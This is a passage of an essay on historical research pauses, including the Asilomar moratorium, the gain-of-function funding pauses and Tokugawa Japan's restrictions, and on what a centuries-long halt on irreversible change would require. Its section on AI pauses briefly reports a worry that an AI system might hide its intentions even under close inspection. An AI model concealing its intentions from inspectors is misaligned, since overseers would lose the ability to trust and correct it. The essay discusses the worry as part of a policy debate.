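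It is harder to say whether the pause won public consent. Berg believes it did, because the scientists who raised the alarm had the most to gain from the research, and they let journalists watch them argue. Yet Fredrickson, who became director of the NIH and had to write the guidelines, describes about five years of recriminations after Asilomar. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held angry hearings, an environmental group sued, and members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate the research, none of which passed. The moratorium may have made scientists more credible, but it did not settle the matter with the public. Fredrickson came to think that adding lay members to the NIH committee in 1978 did much to calm the dispute.

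Some critics object to who took part. Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, asked the conference to continue the moratorium until the public had a say, but the conference never formally discussed its letter. Hurlbut argues in *Taking responsibility* (2025) that Asilomar's real legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves. Shobita Parthasarathy, whose criticism appears in the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025), suggests that the conference may have made it harder for scientists to take the world's concerns about new technologies seriously. Others complain that the participants ignored biological weapons, gene therapy and genetically modified crops. Berg replies that those were still far in the future, and that the scientists had to deal first with the experiments they were about to do. This is a reasonable defence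 of a seven-month pause, but it also means that the scientists left some of the largest questions for later.

### The gain-of-function funding pause

The controversial kind of gain-of-function research gives a virus new abilities so that scientists can study how it might become more dangerous in nature. In 2012 two groups made headlines for altering the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Researchers then stopped H5N1 work for a year, according to The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. In 2014 a series of accidents at federal laboratories, including one that might have exposed as many as 75 scientists to anthrax, alarmed the US government.

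In October 2014 the U.S. government stopped funding new research that makes influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or helps them spread between mammals in droplets from the nose and mouth, according to CenterWatch's *U.S. government institutes funding pause on gain-of-function research*. SARS and MERS are coronaviruses that can cause severe pneumonia. The pause applied only to federal money, and Mind Matters' *U.S. Moratorium(ish) on Gain-of-Function Research* (2021) notes an exception for research in the national interest.

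The freeze on funding gain-of-function studies had no set end date and was to last until there was a new federal policy on funding them. Chemistry World's *US biomedical agency lifts three-year-old funding freeze on ‘gain-of-function’ studies* describes a formal assessment of the risks and benefits. Officials already knew that influenza and SARS could kill large numbers of people, so they were trying to agree on which experiments were worth the danger and who should decide. Most of what they learned was about how to judge proposals.

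The US funding pause on gain-of-function research lasted three years and two months, about five times as long as the recombinant DNA moratorium. On 19 December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services published a framework for research on "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", meaning germs that scientists have made more likely to cause a pandemic. BioCentury's *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research* (2017) explains that an independent panel would first assess a proposal's safety, benefits, risks and ethics, and the department would then consider it. NIH (2017) lifted the pause the same day, saying that the research helps scientists understand fast-changing germs and develop defences against them. The country had gone without that benefit during the pause. In CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, experts welcomed the framework, but some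 said it left important questions open, such as how to publish the results responsibly.

*Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, from ASPR, the HHS office responsible for health emergencies, lists only four projects that went through the new process. Scientific reviewers had approved two of them in 2013, and when the pause stopped them, the funder moved the money to other work within the same grants. An earlier HHS version of the list shows that the funder did not send the two projects for the new review until 2018. Keeping the research teams funded while they waited probably helped the pause end smoothly.

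The total was only four, perhaps because little research of this kind exists or because funders seldom labelled it that way. Critics suspect the second. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* reports that an NIH committee judged work on hybrid coronaviruses during the pause to fall outside the definition. Some of the hybrids later made mice with certain human genes sicker. NIH officials maintained that the experiments did not meet the definition, which the advocacy group and other critics dispute. Mind Matters repeats a harsher charge from *Vanity Fair*, in which an unnamed official said that researchers had "gone wink-wink" and continued regardless. An anonymous, second-hand remark is weak evidence that many people broke the rules, but the dispute about the mice does point to a flaw in the pause.

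Berg and his co-signatories had described the forbidden experiments mainly by their ingredients, so a biologist planning to join tumour-virus DNA to a bacterial ring of DNA could tell beforehand that her experiment was covered. The 2014 pause covered experiments that would make a virus more harmful or more contagious, and scientists often cannot know whether an experiment will do that until they have done it. Officials had to predict the result to decide whether the rule applied, and the people who knew the research best had an interest in predicting that nothing bad would happen. A broader definition would have caught more borderline cases, but also more ordinary research. The same unnamed official claimed that a ban on gain-of-function research would amount to a ban on all virology.

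In May 2024 the White House published a broader policy to replace the framework, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before it was due, President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until officials had written another policy, which they were given 120 days to do. This second pause covered any infectious agent or toxin, while the 2014 pause had covered only three groups of viruses. The condition for ending it was much the same as in 2014, but this time there was a deadline.

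### Why the pauses stayed limited

Both completed pauses had a narrow target and a specific task that would end them. In 1974 the task was to hold a conference by early the next year, and in 2014 it was to write a policy. New rules replaced each pause, so people who were still worried did not have to choose between a ban and no restrictions. The 1974 deadline probably explains part of why that pause was shorter, although 150 scientists could also agree among themselves more easily than a government could weigh the risk of a pandemic.

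The scientists affected by the pauses also wanted them to end, and at Asilomar they were the ones voting. The evening before the vote, lawyers had warned them about negligence claims and government regulation, which Fredrickson thinks made them more determined to reach an agreement before they left. They finished at about noon on the final day because the conference was ending, although the evidence had not yet come in. A deadline can therefore keep a pause short without ensuring a good decision at the end. If gene splicing had been as dangerous as some of them feared, their eagerness to resume could have been disastrous.

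Neither pause required anything like the world government that Hanson thinks a general halt would need. The NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects in the United States, so it could punish a laboratory by withholding money. Canada and several western European countries agreed to follow its guidelines, so researchers had less reason to move abroad. In 2014 the government imposed the pause by stopping funding. But the conditions were easy. Gene splicing had no practical applications yet when the moratorium began, and very few people in the world could do it. The 2014 pause did not bind laboratories without federal funding, which the government could only encourage to stop voluntarily.

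### Whether they prevented irreversible change

Berg and his colleagues feared an irreversible change, the escape of a harmful new organism that would multiply beyond anyone's control. Their experiments seem to have been harmless, so the moratorium probably prevented no such escape. It also did not stop gene splicing from becoming a permanent part of medicine, farming and industry. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Herbert Boyer, who had signed the letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, traces the later rapid growth of biotechnology, which changed the world economy, back to Asilomar.

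The moratorium shaped how biologists work. Before it, many handled viruses on open tables and sucked cultures into glass tubes by mouth, protected only by a plug of cotton. Afterwards they had graded containment, weakened strains and a committee to review their plans. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Money and murder* reports that the safety protocols from Asilomar are still in force in the United States and have greatly influenced regulations elsewhere. A seven-month pause led to rules that have lasted about fifty years. Biologists might have adopted similar rules without it, but the moratorium made them agree on rules while the field was still small.

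The gain-of-function pause came too late to prevent one irreversible change, because the two groups had already published their methods for altering bird flu in 2012. It may have prevented an accident, but if the paused work had a 1 per cent chance of a serious escape each year, there would have been a 97 per cent chance of no escape in three years even without the pause. Researchers could submit the delayed projects again in 2018, and the work would again carry any risk that the new reviewers did not catch.

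## What blocking irreversible change for centuries would take

Both biology pauses applied to a fairly small number of scientists, many of whom depended on government money. A general halt would have to restrain nearly everyone for longer than most of today's states have existed.

### Why Hanson expects a world government

Hanson compares a general halt with preventing "a few exceptional and localized existential risks", such as nuclear war, asteroids and pandemics. These are already hard to prevent, but the people trying know what to look for. A few observatories can watch for asteroids. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and making them takes large plants and rare materials. Dangerous viruses are harder to track because many laboratories can handle them, but inspectors can still work from a list of germs and ignore anyone who has none.

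Nobody could write such a list for a general halt. In the car-dependent city, no single house on the outskirts makes the change irreversible. To prevent the change, an authority would have to limit houses, roads or cars in every city before anyone could tell which cities would change. A planning department can do this fairly gently by refusing permission to build beyond a line on a map. But people don't need permission to want fewer children, drop a grandparent's dialect or stop going to church, and these changes can be as hard to reverse as a suburb. To prevent them, the authority would have to influence what parents tell their children. It would also need powers to deal with changes that its founders had not foreseen. Hanson is right that such a body would deserve to be called a government, because it would have open-ended powers over ordinary life in every country.

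The authority could let most changes happen and step in only when one was about to become irreversible, but it would have to know when that was. In Arthur's model, the point comes when one technology's lead reaches three. Nobody knows the threshold for real technologies. Acting early would stop many harmless changes, while acting late would require force because small incentives would no longer work.

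### Decisions that come before the reflection

Stocker objects that some irreversible political choices, including those about nuclear war, pandemics and uncontrolled AI, may have to be made before the Long Reflection can examine them. He sees the same circularity in keeping the reflection going. Anyone who expects to gain by breaking off the reflection has a reason to do so, and he thinks only authoritarian institutions could restrain such people, but those institutions would have to be set up first. People might be more patient if they lived long enough to see the reflection end, but whether to extend human life that far is another question the reflection is supposed to answer.

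He considers the possibility that enormously powerful computers might do all the thinking in a few days, so that nobody would have to hold back for centuries. But people would still have to build the computers, and they might commit themselves to a terrible future while doing it.

How much this matters depends on whether later generations could undo the early decisions. Stocker thinks they might be able to repair environmental damage, but not to reverse changes to human nature or certain political reforms. A treaty that expired after twenty years would leave the reflection fairly free, but a world government would not, because it would have to be strong enough to stop a large country from leaving. Removing a government that strong would probably take more coordination than its subjects could manage, so founding it would itself be a practically irreversible change. The founders could set a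 date for it to dissolve, but they would be relying on the government to obey.

### Competition between countries

Without a world government, a halt would depend on every country choosing restraint. The political scientist Allan Dafoe has tried to explain why such restraint rarely lasts. He examines technological determinism, the view that technology shapes society more than people's choices shape technology. Historians who study inventions closely tend to reject this view because they find people arguing and making decisions at every stage, while scholars who study thousands of years at once tend to find it more plausible because they see the same trends in many places.

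Dafoe thinks that each group is right at its own scale, and that military and economic competition connects them. In a 2025 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he recalled the saying that technology merely opens a door, and answered that competition "forces us through". Most groups can ignore a new technology, but if one group adopts it and becomes richer or stronger, the others have to adopt it too or gradually lose land, trade and people to that group. The technology spreads even if most people would have preferred to do without it.

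This pressure is easy to miss because wars are rare, but Dafoe argues that governments anticipate them and adjust beforehand. In an example he takes from the historian Thomas Hughes, Britain kept small local power stations, which suited its tradition of local democracy, until the pressures of war made their extra cost too great and it adopted a national grid. Milner and Solstad similarly argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that competition between states makes leaders more willing to speed up the adoption of technology, because they want to avoid attack or coercion.

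Dafoe acknowledges that military competition has declined greatly in modern times. His theory also covers only changes that give somebody an advantage, and a country gains little over its rivals when its people adopt new slang or a new style of house. Hanson's correlated local choices drive those changes, which would continue even in a world at perfect peace. A general halt therefore has to overcome both rivalry between states and drift within them. Uniting the world under one authority would remove most of the rivalry but would not by itself stop the drift.

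The rivalry would end under what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its territory, including taxation. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a sufficiently powerful and friendly machine. It could also be a moral code that everyone followed because its followers treated each other better than they treated outsiders.

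Hanson's world government is thus only one type of singleton, and others might be much less visible in daily life. Bostrom imagines a machine that enforced a few background conditions and otherwise left people alone. This weakens Hanson's claim if the aim is to prevent wars or a race to settle the stars. Bostrom even cites a 1998 model by Hanson himself that predicts a wasteful settlement race if there is no singleton. The example weakens the claim much less if the aim is to halt change in general, because such a machine would leave languages, cities and families free to change. A moral code strict enough to prevent all of those changes would be at least as intrusive as a government, with neighbours enforcing it instead of police.

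Bostrom also points out that when a country stagnates, its people can emigrate, foreign ideas can get in, and other countries may overtake it or intervene. None of this can rescue a stagnant singleton, because nothing exists outside it. He thinks a good singleton should deliberately keep a variety of societies within its borders, but under a general halt those societies could not try anything new that might prove irreversible.

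### How long a halt could last

A halt has to hold every year, so its chance of lasting n years is (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula as for humanity's survival, but with p as the yearly chance that the halt breaks down. If that chance is 1 per cent, a halt has a 97 per cent chance of lasting three years, roughly the length of the gain-of-function funding pause. It has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and a 5 per cent chance of lasting three centuries.

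| Yearly chance of breakdown | Lasts 3 years | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 300 years | Lasts 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 37% | 5% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 0.035% | 99.9% | 97% | 90% | 70% |
| 0.01% | 99.97% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

For a regime to have a 90 per cent chance of lasting 300 years, its yearly risk of breakdown must be no more than 1 − 0.9^(1/300), or about 0.035 per cent. That is one breakdown in about 2,850 years, and no government has a record long enough to demonstrate a rate that low.

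The requirement is much stricter if many countries have to cooperate. Suppose 200 countries each decide independently whether to comply, and one defection is enough to end the halt. For the halt to have the same 90 per cent chance of lasting 300 years, each country's yearly risk of defecting would have to be about one in 570,000. The best argument for a single authority is that it would replace these 200 decisions with one.

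The formula assumes that the risk is the same every year and that one year's events don't affect the next. Neither is likely. The risk might fall as people got used to the rules, and Bostrom thinks a singleton with good enough surveillance could be stable forever. But the risk might also rise. Dafoe points out that discoveries tend to become easier as the things they depend on get cheaper. Researchers had the main ideas behind neural networks long before computers were cheap enough to make much use of them, and once computing is very cheap, any doctoral student can experiment. A ban on one invention would therefore become harder to enforce each decade unless the authority also stopped progress in neighbouring fields, which could turn a narrow halt into a general one.

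Uncertainty about the yearly risk also raises the chance that a regime will last, even if the average risk stays the same. Suppose a regime is equally likely to be sturdy, with a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, or fragile, with a yearly risk of 1.9 per cent, so that the average is still 1 per cent. A sturdy regime has a 74 per cent chance of lasting 300 years and a fragile one has almost none, so the overall chance is 37 per cent, compared with 5 per cent if the yearly risk is known to be 1 per cent. Nobody knows the yearly risk precisely enough to use the 5 per cent figure as a forecast.

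Stocker argues that groups are more likely to break a halt if they expect it to fail. Suppose a group would gain 30 by being the first to break the halt and settle other stars, and 100 if the halt ran its full course. If the group thinks the halt has a 90 per cent chance of success, waiting is worth 90, so it waits. If it thinks the chance is 5 per cent, waiting is worth 5, so it breaks the halt unless someone can threaten it with a penalty of more than 25. Each group that reasons this way makes success less likely, which gives the next group more reason to defect. Stocker compares this to the Allies' position in the Second World War, when it may have been rational for them to build nuclear weapons to deny the Axis powers a monopoly, despite the danger to everyone.

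Stocker concludes that everybody would know the reflection had zero chance of being completed. That goes too far, because in this example confidence sustains itself just as doubt does. But the example optimistically assumes that the group will be alive to collect its 100. Under present lifespans, nobody alive at the start of a 300-year halt would see the end of it, so people who care only about themselves would gain nothing by waiting, however confident they were. People would have to care a great deal about their descendants, or the penalty alone would have to keep them from breaking the halt.

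### Tokugawa Japan

The nearest historical case is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, a family of military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1868. They severely restricted contact with the outside world for 214 years, from 1639, when they expelled the Portuguese, to 1853, when American warships arrived. Restrictions with a 1 per cent chance of ending each year would have about a 12 per cent chance of lasting that long. We can't learn much about the usual risk from this case, because people discuss Tokugawa Japan for how long its restrictions lasted and forget the many policies that collapsed after a decade.

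Vaporis (2012), in *Regulating Foreign Relations*, translates the main orders on foreign contact that Japan's government sent to its officials in the port of Nagasaki. The order of 1635 forbade Japanese ships and people to go abroad, and set the death penalty for anyone who left secretly or came home after living overseas. Informers would receive a hundred pieces of silver for revealing a high-ranking Christian priest, since the government saw the missionaries and their supporters as a threat to its power. In 1639 it ordered officials to destroy any Portuguese ship that insisted on coming and to behead everyone on board. A rule from 1605 had already limited the size of ships so that nobody could build one fit for the ocean.

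Besides using executions, the shoguns made the regional lords spend long periods in the capital, Edo, and keep their wives and heirs there, effectively as hostages. The journeys and second households used up money that the lords might have spent on rebellion. Three outlying lords handled relations with Korea, the Ryukyu islands to the south and the Ainu people to the north. Each received a monopoly on the trade, so the lords best placed to break the rules had something to gain by keeping them. According to Vaporis, the government expelled the Portuguese only after the Dutch had assured it that they could replace the lost trade.

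The historian Arano Yasunori argues in *Foreign Relations in Early Modern Japan* that "national seclusion" is a misleading name, because Japan still traded through Nagasaki and the territories of three lords. Trade with China and Korea actually increased after the Portuguese left. After China relaxed its own restrictions in 1684, the number of Chinese ships visiting Nagasaki rose from between 20 and 30 to more than 100. The Japanese government cut foreign trade in the early eighteenth century because it was worried about running out of silver and copper. It encouraged Japanese producers of silk and ginseng to replace the imports, so restricting trade led to changes in domestic production.

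The Tokugawa government came closest to a general halt in 1721, with a "Law for New Items" that was meant to stop anyone from making any new type of product. The Japan Patent Office's *A History of System of Industrial Property Rights* describes the law but does not explain how officials enforced it, or whether they managed to. The government kept ships from crossing the ocean for two centuries, but other rules of the time worked badly. According to Samurai Archives, a wiki on Japanese history, the government limited the size of the lords' processions in the same year, and most lords continued to far exceed the limit for many years. It also repeated its ban on newspapers and on the singers who sold them in the streets of the capital, then strengthened the ban a year later, "but to little effect".

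The government also wanted some things to change. In 1720, a year before the law against new products, it lifted a ban on importing foreign books. In the usual account, summarised in The Japan Times' *History of homegrown Japanese science finally adds up* (2003), young scholars then spread "Dutch learning" across the country and prepared the way for its later modernisation. In 1722 the shogun ordered paintings from the Dutch, and five arrived four years later.

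Firearms are the most disputed part of the story. Dafoe says that the government gathered the gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until Japan had lost the technology. He is roughly right about the gunmakers. From 1607 the government authorised only one centre of production, and it later paid gunmakers there a salary whether or not they made guns. But historians of Japanese firearms reject the claim that Japan lost the technology. By one estimate, 150,000 to 200,000 guns remained in circulation throughout the period, many of them in villages, where farmers used them to scare deer and wild boar away from crops. In Sakai, another gunmaking town, output rose from about 290 guns a year in the 1620s to about 2,500 in the 1660s before falling.

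The correction weakens Dafoe's example but arguably supports his theory, because Japan's restrictions lasted while competition was unusually weak. After a rebellion in 1637 and 1638, Japan had no serious war at home or abroad until the nineteenth century, so its lords had little reason to buy better guns. Its neighbours were not pressing it either. Arano shows that China and Korea had comparable restrictions on travel and trade, and he credits the region's system of official contacts with helping to keep the peace. Japan was also an island, as Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, points out, and a country on the open plains of Asia could not have fallen so far behind without fearing invasion.

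Japan's restrictions ended when competition returned. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships that could move against the wind. He demonstrated his cannon, gave the Japanese white flags to signal when they wanted a bombardment to stop, and said he would come back with more ships. Officials protested that isolation was "ancestral law", although Vaporis doubts that the original orders were meant to isolate the country at all. Japan signed a diplomatic treaty in 1854 and a full commercial treaty in 1858. After fifteen years of upheaval the shoguns fell, and the new government set out to learn everything it could from the West. Two centuries of restraint did little to slow Japan once they were over. Less than ninety years after Perry's arrival, it was fighting the United States and Britain for control of Asia.

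The Tokugawa shogunate's record gives some support to defenders of a long halt. The shogunate governed only one country and had seventeenth-century means of communication, yet it kept a few strict prohibitions in force for more than two hundred years. Modern surveillance would make the task easier, and a world authority would face no outside power like the one that sent Commodore Perry. But the prohibitions that held were about foreigners, ships and religion. While they were in force, cities grew, new industries replaced imports, and scholars studied European science. The Tokugawa preserved their own rule for a long time but did not prevent practically irreversible change, and many people died for breaking the rules.

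### The long static past

Some of Hanson's critics reply that a nearly static world would not be unusual. For most of human history, people lived much as their grandparents had, and stone tools in some periods hardly changed for tens of thousands of years. An economy growing at 0.01 per cent a year takes about 6,900 years to double, compared with 35 years at 2 per cent. The critics add that many people still dislike change, such as new blocks of flats in quiet suburbs.

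This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks human beings could not bear a static society. But Hanson claims that a halt is inconsistent with "our familiar world", and the Stone Age was not much like it. Nobody had to enforce stability then, because people were few and poor, news travelled at walking pace, and a good idea could easily die with the person who had it. A modern halt would have to restrain eight billion people who can read about each other's inventions within minutes and already know how to make most of them. To recreate the old conditions, an authority would have to remove much of today's knowledge and wealth, which would be a larger irreversible change than most of those it was trying to stop.

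The past was also less static than it looks. Farming took thousands of years to spread, and nobody decided on it for humanity as a whole. Dafoe notes that it probably made the typical person less healthy. But farmers could feed more people on the same land, and once their numbers had grown, they could not go back to hunting and gathering without most of them starving. People had thousands of years to think about farming, but no one could have acted on their conclusions for everyone.

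### Ord's bare minimum

Ord does not want the kind of government that Hanson describes. In *The Precipice* he distinguishes stronger international cooperation from a politically uniform world with a single point of control, which he warns could make catastrophe more likely by leading to global totalitarianism or permanently locking in bad values. He guesses that humanity could reach existential security with "the bare minimum of internationally binding constraints" needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. He considers options ranging from improving minor agencies to reforming the UN Security Council or creating new institutions.

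A narrow ban could be enough for some purposes. A ship that could settle another star would be enormous and expensive, and very few countries could build one. Inspectors would know what to look for, and other countries could act together against an offender. A few narrow international bans have already lasted for decades. A ban lasting several centuries would still need a yearly risk of failure far below 1 per cent, but it would not require anyone to watch over families or languages.

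Genetic changes to human beings are a harder case, and Ord gives them as an example of a step that should wait. A short list of binding rules might control the work if it needed rare equipment. But if an ordinary clinic could do it, enforcing the ban would mean supervising clinics in every country for centuries, and some governments would be tempted to ignore violations because their citizens wanted the treatment. Ord's minimum constraints would then have to extend well beyond one or two countries, and they would start to resemble the authority he hopes to avoid.

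Rules that bind only states and forbid only acts that endanger all of humanity cannot bring about a general halt. They cannot keep a town from spreading along a new road or a language from dying out. Ord can accept this, since he denies proposing a ban on all new technology, but he then has to accept the changes that new technology brings. After three centuries, nearly all the buildings, machines and roads in use would have been built since the reflection began. The people debating humanity's future would have grown up among them, and ideas of a good life would probably have changed as much as the cities.

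## How a long halt changes society and may fail to end

Hanson also argues that if a world authority did stop nearly all practically irreversible change, the halt would change the people living under it, and they might then never end it.

### How a halt could become permanent

A general halt would allow little except philosophical discussion and the work needed to support it. Children would grow up in towns that looked as they had in their grandparents' time. After enough generations, Hanson expects many people to see such a world as proper and even ideal.

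He then supposes that ending the halt would take a strong consensus. If so, a small group of people who have come to love stasis could prolong it by refusing to consent, without persuading anyone else. If 200 countries must all consent and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of objecting, the chance that none objects is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. With a vote every 25 years, the halt would last nearly 190 years on average. If habit raises each country's chance of objecting to 5 per cent, the chance of unanimous consent falls to about one in 28,500, and the average wait is more than 700,000 years. Real objections would not be independent. The same countries would probably object each time, so repeated votes would help even less.

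A halt like this would itself be a practically irreversible change. People could in principle end it by all agreeing to, but nobody could bring about that agreement.

However, the consensus rule is Hanson's assumption. Ord asks only that people be sufficiently confident about the broad shape of their goal, and he would accept a compromise between the remaining views. If a two-thirds majority of countries could end the halt, a few objectors could not prevent it. But that majority could then commit everyone's descendants to a future that people would have rejected after a longer discussion. People can reconsider a decision to continue the halt, while a decision to end it may be final, so a carefully written constitution would probably make ending the halt harder than continuing it, and Hanson's veto requires only that asymmetry.

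The philosophers' calculations don't show when a pause should end either. If Ord is right that a year's delay loses one part in five billion of humanity's potential, another year of thought is worthwhile whenever it improves the expected outcome by more than that, which could be true every year for a very long time. At Ord's rate, reducing the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point would justify a delay of 50 million years. Stocker asks why people who were able to run a philosophy project for 10,000 years would ever want to stop.

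The evidence about attitudes is mixed. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, points out that eastern Germans are still more likely than western Germans to vote for socialist politicians, decades after reunification, which suggests that attitudes formed under a regime can outlast it. But East Germans brought down their regime in 1989 after forty years of communist rule, and Tokugawa Japan dropped its "ancestral law" of isolation within a few years of Perry's arrival.

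Hanson says both that a general halt is nearly impossible and that it might last forever. These claims are compatible if most attempts would fail early and the few survivors would be unusually strong. In the earlier example, a regime is equally likely to be sturdy, with a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of breakdown, or fragile, with a 1.9 per cent risk. If it survives 300 years, the chance that it is sturdy rises from 50 to 99.6 per cent. By the time the philosophers had finished, they would almost certainly face a regime that was very hard to remove.

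### Reasoning in a static society

Even if a halt ended on time, people might reach worse conclusions during it than they would in ordinary life. Larks argues in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* that people reason well partly because they suffer when they reason badly. A tribe with destructive customs eventually fails to hunt. War has favoured groups that understood the world, and commerce favours firms that know what their customers want. Without these pressures, Larks fears, ideas would spread because they are fun to believe, make the believer look good, or shame anyone who doubts them.

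The Long Reflection is about moral truth, which hunting and war do not test. Slave-owning states, for example, won wars for thousands of years. Larks anticipates this objection and replies that practical work trains general habits, such as following a chain of logic and listening to new arguments, that are also useful in moral philosophy. That is plausible, but a static world would still have bridges to maintain and diseases to treat, so many engineers and doctors would still do practical work.

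Japan's isolation is a weak historical example. Larks knows of no great advance that Japan made during this period, but the country was never fully closed, and the mathematician Seki Takakazu worked out determinants there in 1683, before Leibniz did in Europe.

Larks gives a politically charged modern example, claiming that "woke" ideas took firmer hold in universities than in business because a firm that ignores reality loses money, while an academic depends on the opinion of colleagues. Larks offers no measurements, and readers who think some of those ideas are correct will draw the opposite lesson. Academics also compete hard for jobs and grants. Larks complains of p-hacking, in which researchers rerun an analysis until it gives the result they want, but other academics did much of the work of exposing it.

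The argument about economic growth is stronger. At 2 per cent a year, average income rises by about 80 per cent in thirty years, so most people can become richer without taking anything from others. Without growth, a person can gain only if someone else loses. Larks expects people would then put more effort into politics and into moral arguments that they deserve a larger share. Such people choose their conclusion before they start reasoning, and a rule against lying would not stop them. But people in growing economies do this too, and MacAskill does not clearly call for growth to stop.

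MacAskill hopes that migration would help good societies win out during the reflection, because people would leave bad societies for better ones. Larks replies that a society could also attract migrants by relying on its neighbours to raise its workers. If it raised few children, it could be a slightly more pleasant place to live, and it could fill its workplaces with young adults from other countries. MacAskill also considers national population limits, under which a full country would have to turn migrants away however good it was. Larks thinks the United States might already be too powerful to admit any more. This objection holds only if the limits are close to present populations.

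In a reply to the essay, Lukas Gloor adds that much present-day altruism comes from desperation about urgent problems. People in a safe world might never feel that desperation, and might form different values as a result. Gloor does not claim those values would be worse.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, shares some of Larks's worry. In *decoupling deliberation from competition*, Christiano (2021) calls competition an important sanity check and finds it scary to remove. He would prefer to have AI systems continue the competition so that people could think undisturbed. In the discussion below his essay, he guesses that humanity will lose 10 per cent of its potential value through mistakes that the wisest living people could avoid, and that competition might halve this loss. He expects humanity to lose another 10 per cent through harder mistakes, most of which competition would not prevent.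 On these guesses, competition would save about 5 per cent of the value of the future.

Wei Dai, who took part in the same discussion, thinks the total loss could easily exceed 50 per cent. He suggests that standards of argument drift at random, like fashions in clothes, and that good ones spread in the past largely because the societies that had them prevailed over others. Christiano sees little historical evidence that societies slide back permanently, and Dai admits he has no direct evidence of it. Christiano adds that violence and insecure property played a large part in many of the cases where societies did slide back. A peaceful period of reflection would presumably avoid both.

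### A stalled world and its alternatives

A long halt may still be better than no halt, even if society reasons somewhat badly during it. One commenter on Hanson's argument agrees that the Long Reflection is rather dystopian, but prefers even an endless one to extinction, or to economic competition that changes human values beyond recognition. The commenter is thinking of Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, which describes an economy of human minds copied onto computers. Hanson replied that he would prefer an unconstrained Age of Em to an eternal reflection, and that such a world contains much that he values, probably more than today's world does. Evidence about halts cannot settle this part of the disagreement, because the two want different futures.

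The comparison with extinction depends on when the halt begins. In Ord's plan, the reflection starts only after humanity has made extinction very unlikely, so it can remove little further extinction risk. Another commenter expects the danger from AI to be resolved, for better or worse, within a century or two, before a reflection lasting several centuries could reach any conclusions.

A halt that began earlier, to escape some danger, would bring a larger benefit. Suppose it would remove a 10 per cent risk of extinction but might never end, and an endless halt would be worth half as much as a good future. The halt is then the better choice if its chance of never ending is below 20 per cent. If an endless halt would be worth nothing, that chance must be below 10 per cent.

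### Short pauses that become permanent

In 2023 Barnett applied a version of Hanson's worry to AI. He estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society would impose legal restrictions that delayed the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years and had no fixed, predictable end date, though they need not be permanent. By advanced AI he meant systems that could do nearly all human intellectual work for less than 25 dollars an hour.

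Barnett described three ways an indefinite pause on AI might come about. A government could pass an open-ended ban, as many have done for human cloning. It could tighten its rules until they amounted to a ban. Or it could impose a temporary pause and keep extending it, which he thought would happen by default if the pause was to last until companies had proved their systems safe. Many effective altruists worried that a system might hide its intentions even under close inspection. Barnett thought this a weak reason for an indefinite delay, but he doubted that anyone could prove a system safe against it within decades, or perhaps even centuries. Computers would also improve during the pause, so AI might advance suddenly once it ended, and the longer the pause lasted, the more people would fear lifting it. Groups that opposed AI for other reasons, such as fear of losing their jobs, could also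 support the pause.

Barnett's main example is Germany, which announced a three-month moratorium on its oldest nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident in March 2011. Those reactors never restarted. In June parliament voted to close all the others by the end of 2022, and the last three shut in April 2023. The example is less alarming than it sounds, because Germany had already adopted a nuclear phase-out in 2002 and had extended the reactors' lives only in late 2010. The moratorium became permanent because much of the country had long wanted to abandon nuclear power.

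The nuclear test moratorium of 1958, another of his examples, collapsed in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States followed. He says governments later turned the moratorium into the treaty of 1963, but the treaty was a new agreement, and it still allowed tests underground.

Barnett thinks that a pause on AI lasting more than a few decades would plausibly need a global police state. He compares AI to tax havens, which have survived many attempts to abolish them because each one profits from refusing to cooperate, and AI would be far more profitable. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945. Even if a ban made computer hardware eleven times as expensive, that trend would bring the price back down in seven to ten years. Governments would then have to police a growing number of people, along with the exchange of research ideas. He cites Bostrom's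 scenario in which everyone must wear a collar with cameras and microphones that report to the authorities. People living under such a regime for centuries might come to see technological stasis as natural, though Barnett does not consider a permanent pause particularly plausible.

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who wrote in the same 2023 debate, doubted that anyone could establish a worldwide pause. She feared that the global government needed to enforce one would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny, which she considers an existential catastrophe. She thought a pause in only some countries was more realistic, but expected that the other countries would catch up and political pressure would force the pausing countries to resume in a hurry.

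Barnett and Belrose describe opposite failures, a pause that lasts too long and one that ends too suddenly. Which is more likely depends on how much competition the pause leaves in place, because rivals outside it push the participants to resume.

A commenter replied to Barnett that governments would almost certainly give up the pause rather than accept totalitarian rule. If a long pause requires a police state, the pause will therefore probably be short. Barnett answered that about a quarter of the world's people already live in closed autocracies, so totalitarian rule is not a remote possibility. But those people live under separate national governments that still compete with one another.

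### Nuclear power as a precedent

Another participant in the debate, who has catalogued technologies that societies chose not to pursue, thinks both writers overlook a more mundane possibility, that ordinary regulation can halt a technology for decades while the rest of society carries on. In the United States, no nuclear plant begun after 1978 was completed until 2023, because regulators kept tightening the rules until new plants cost too much. Someone told in 1978 about this gap might have expected a war, an economic collapse or a dictatorship to cause it.

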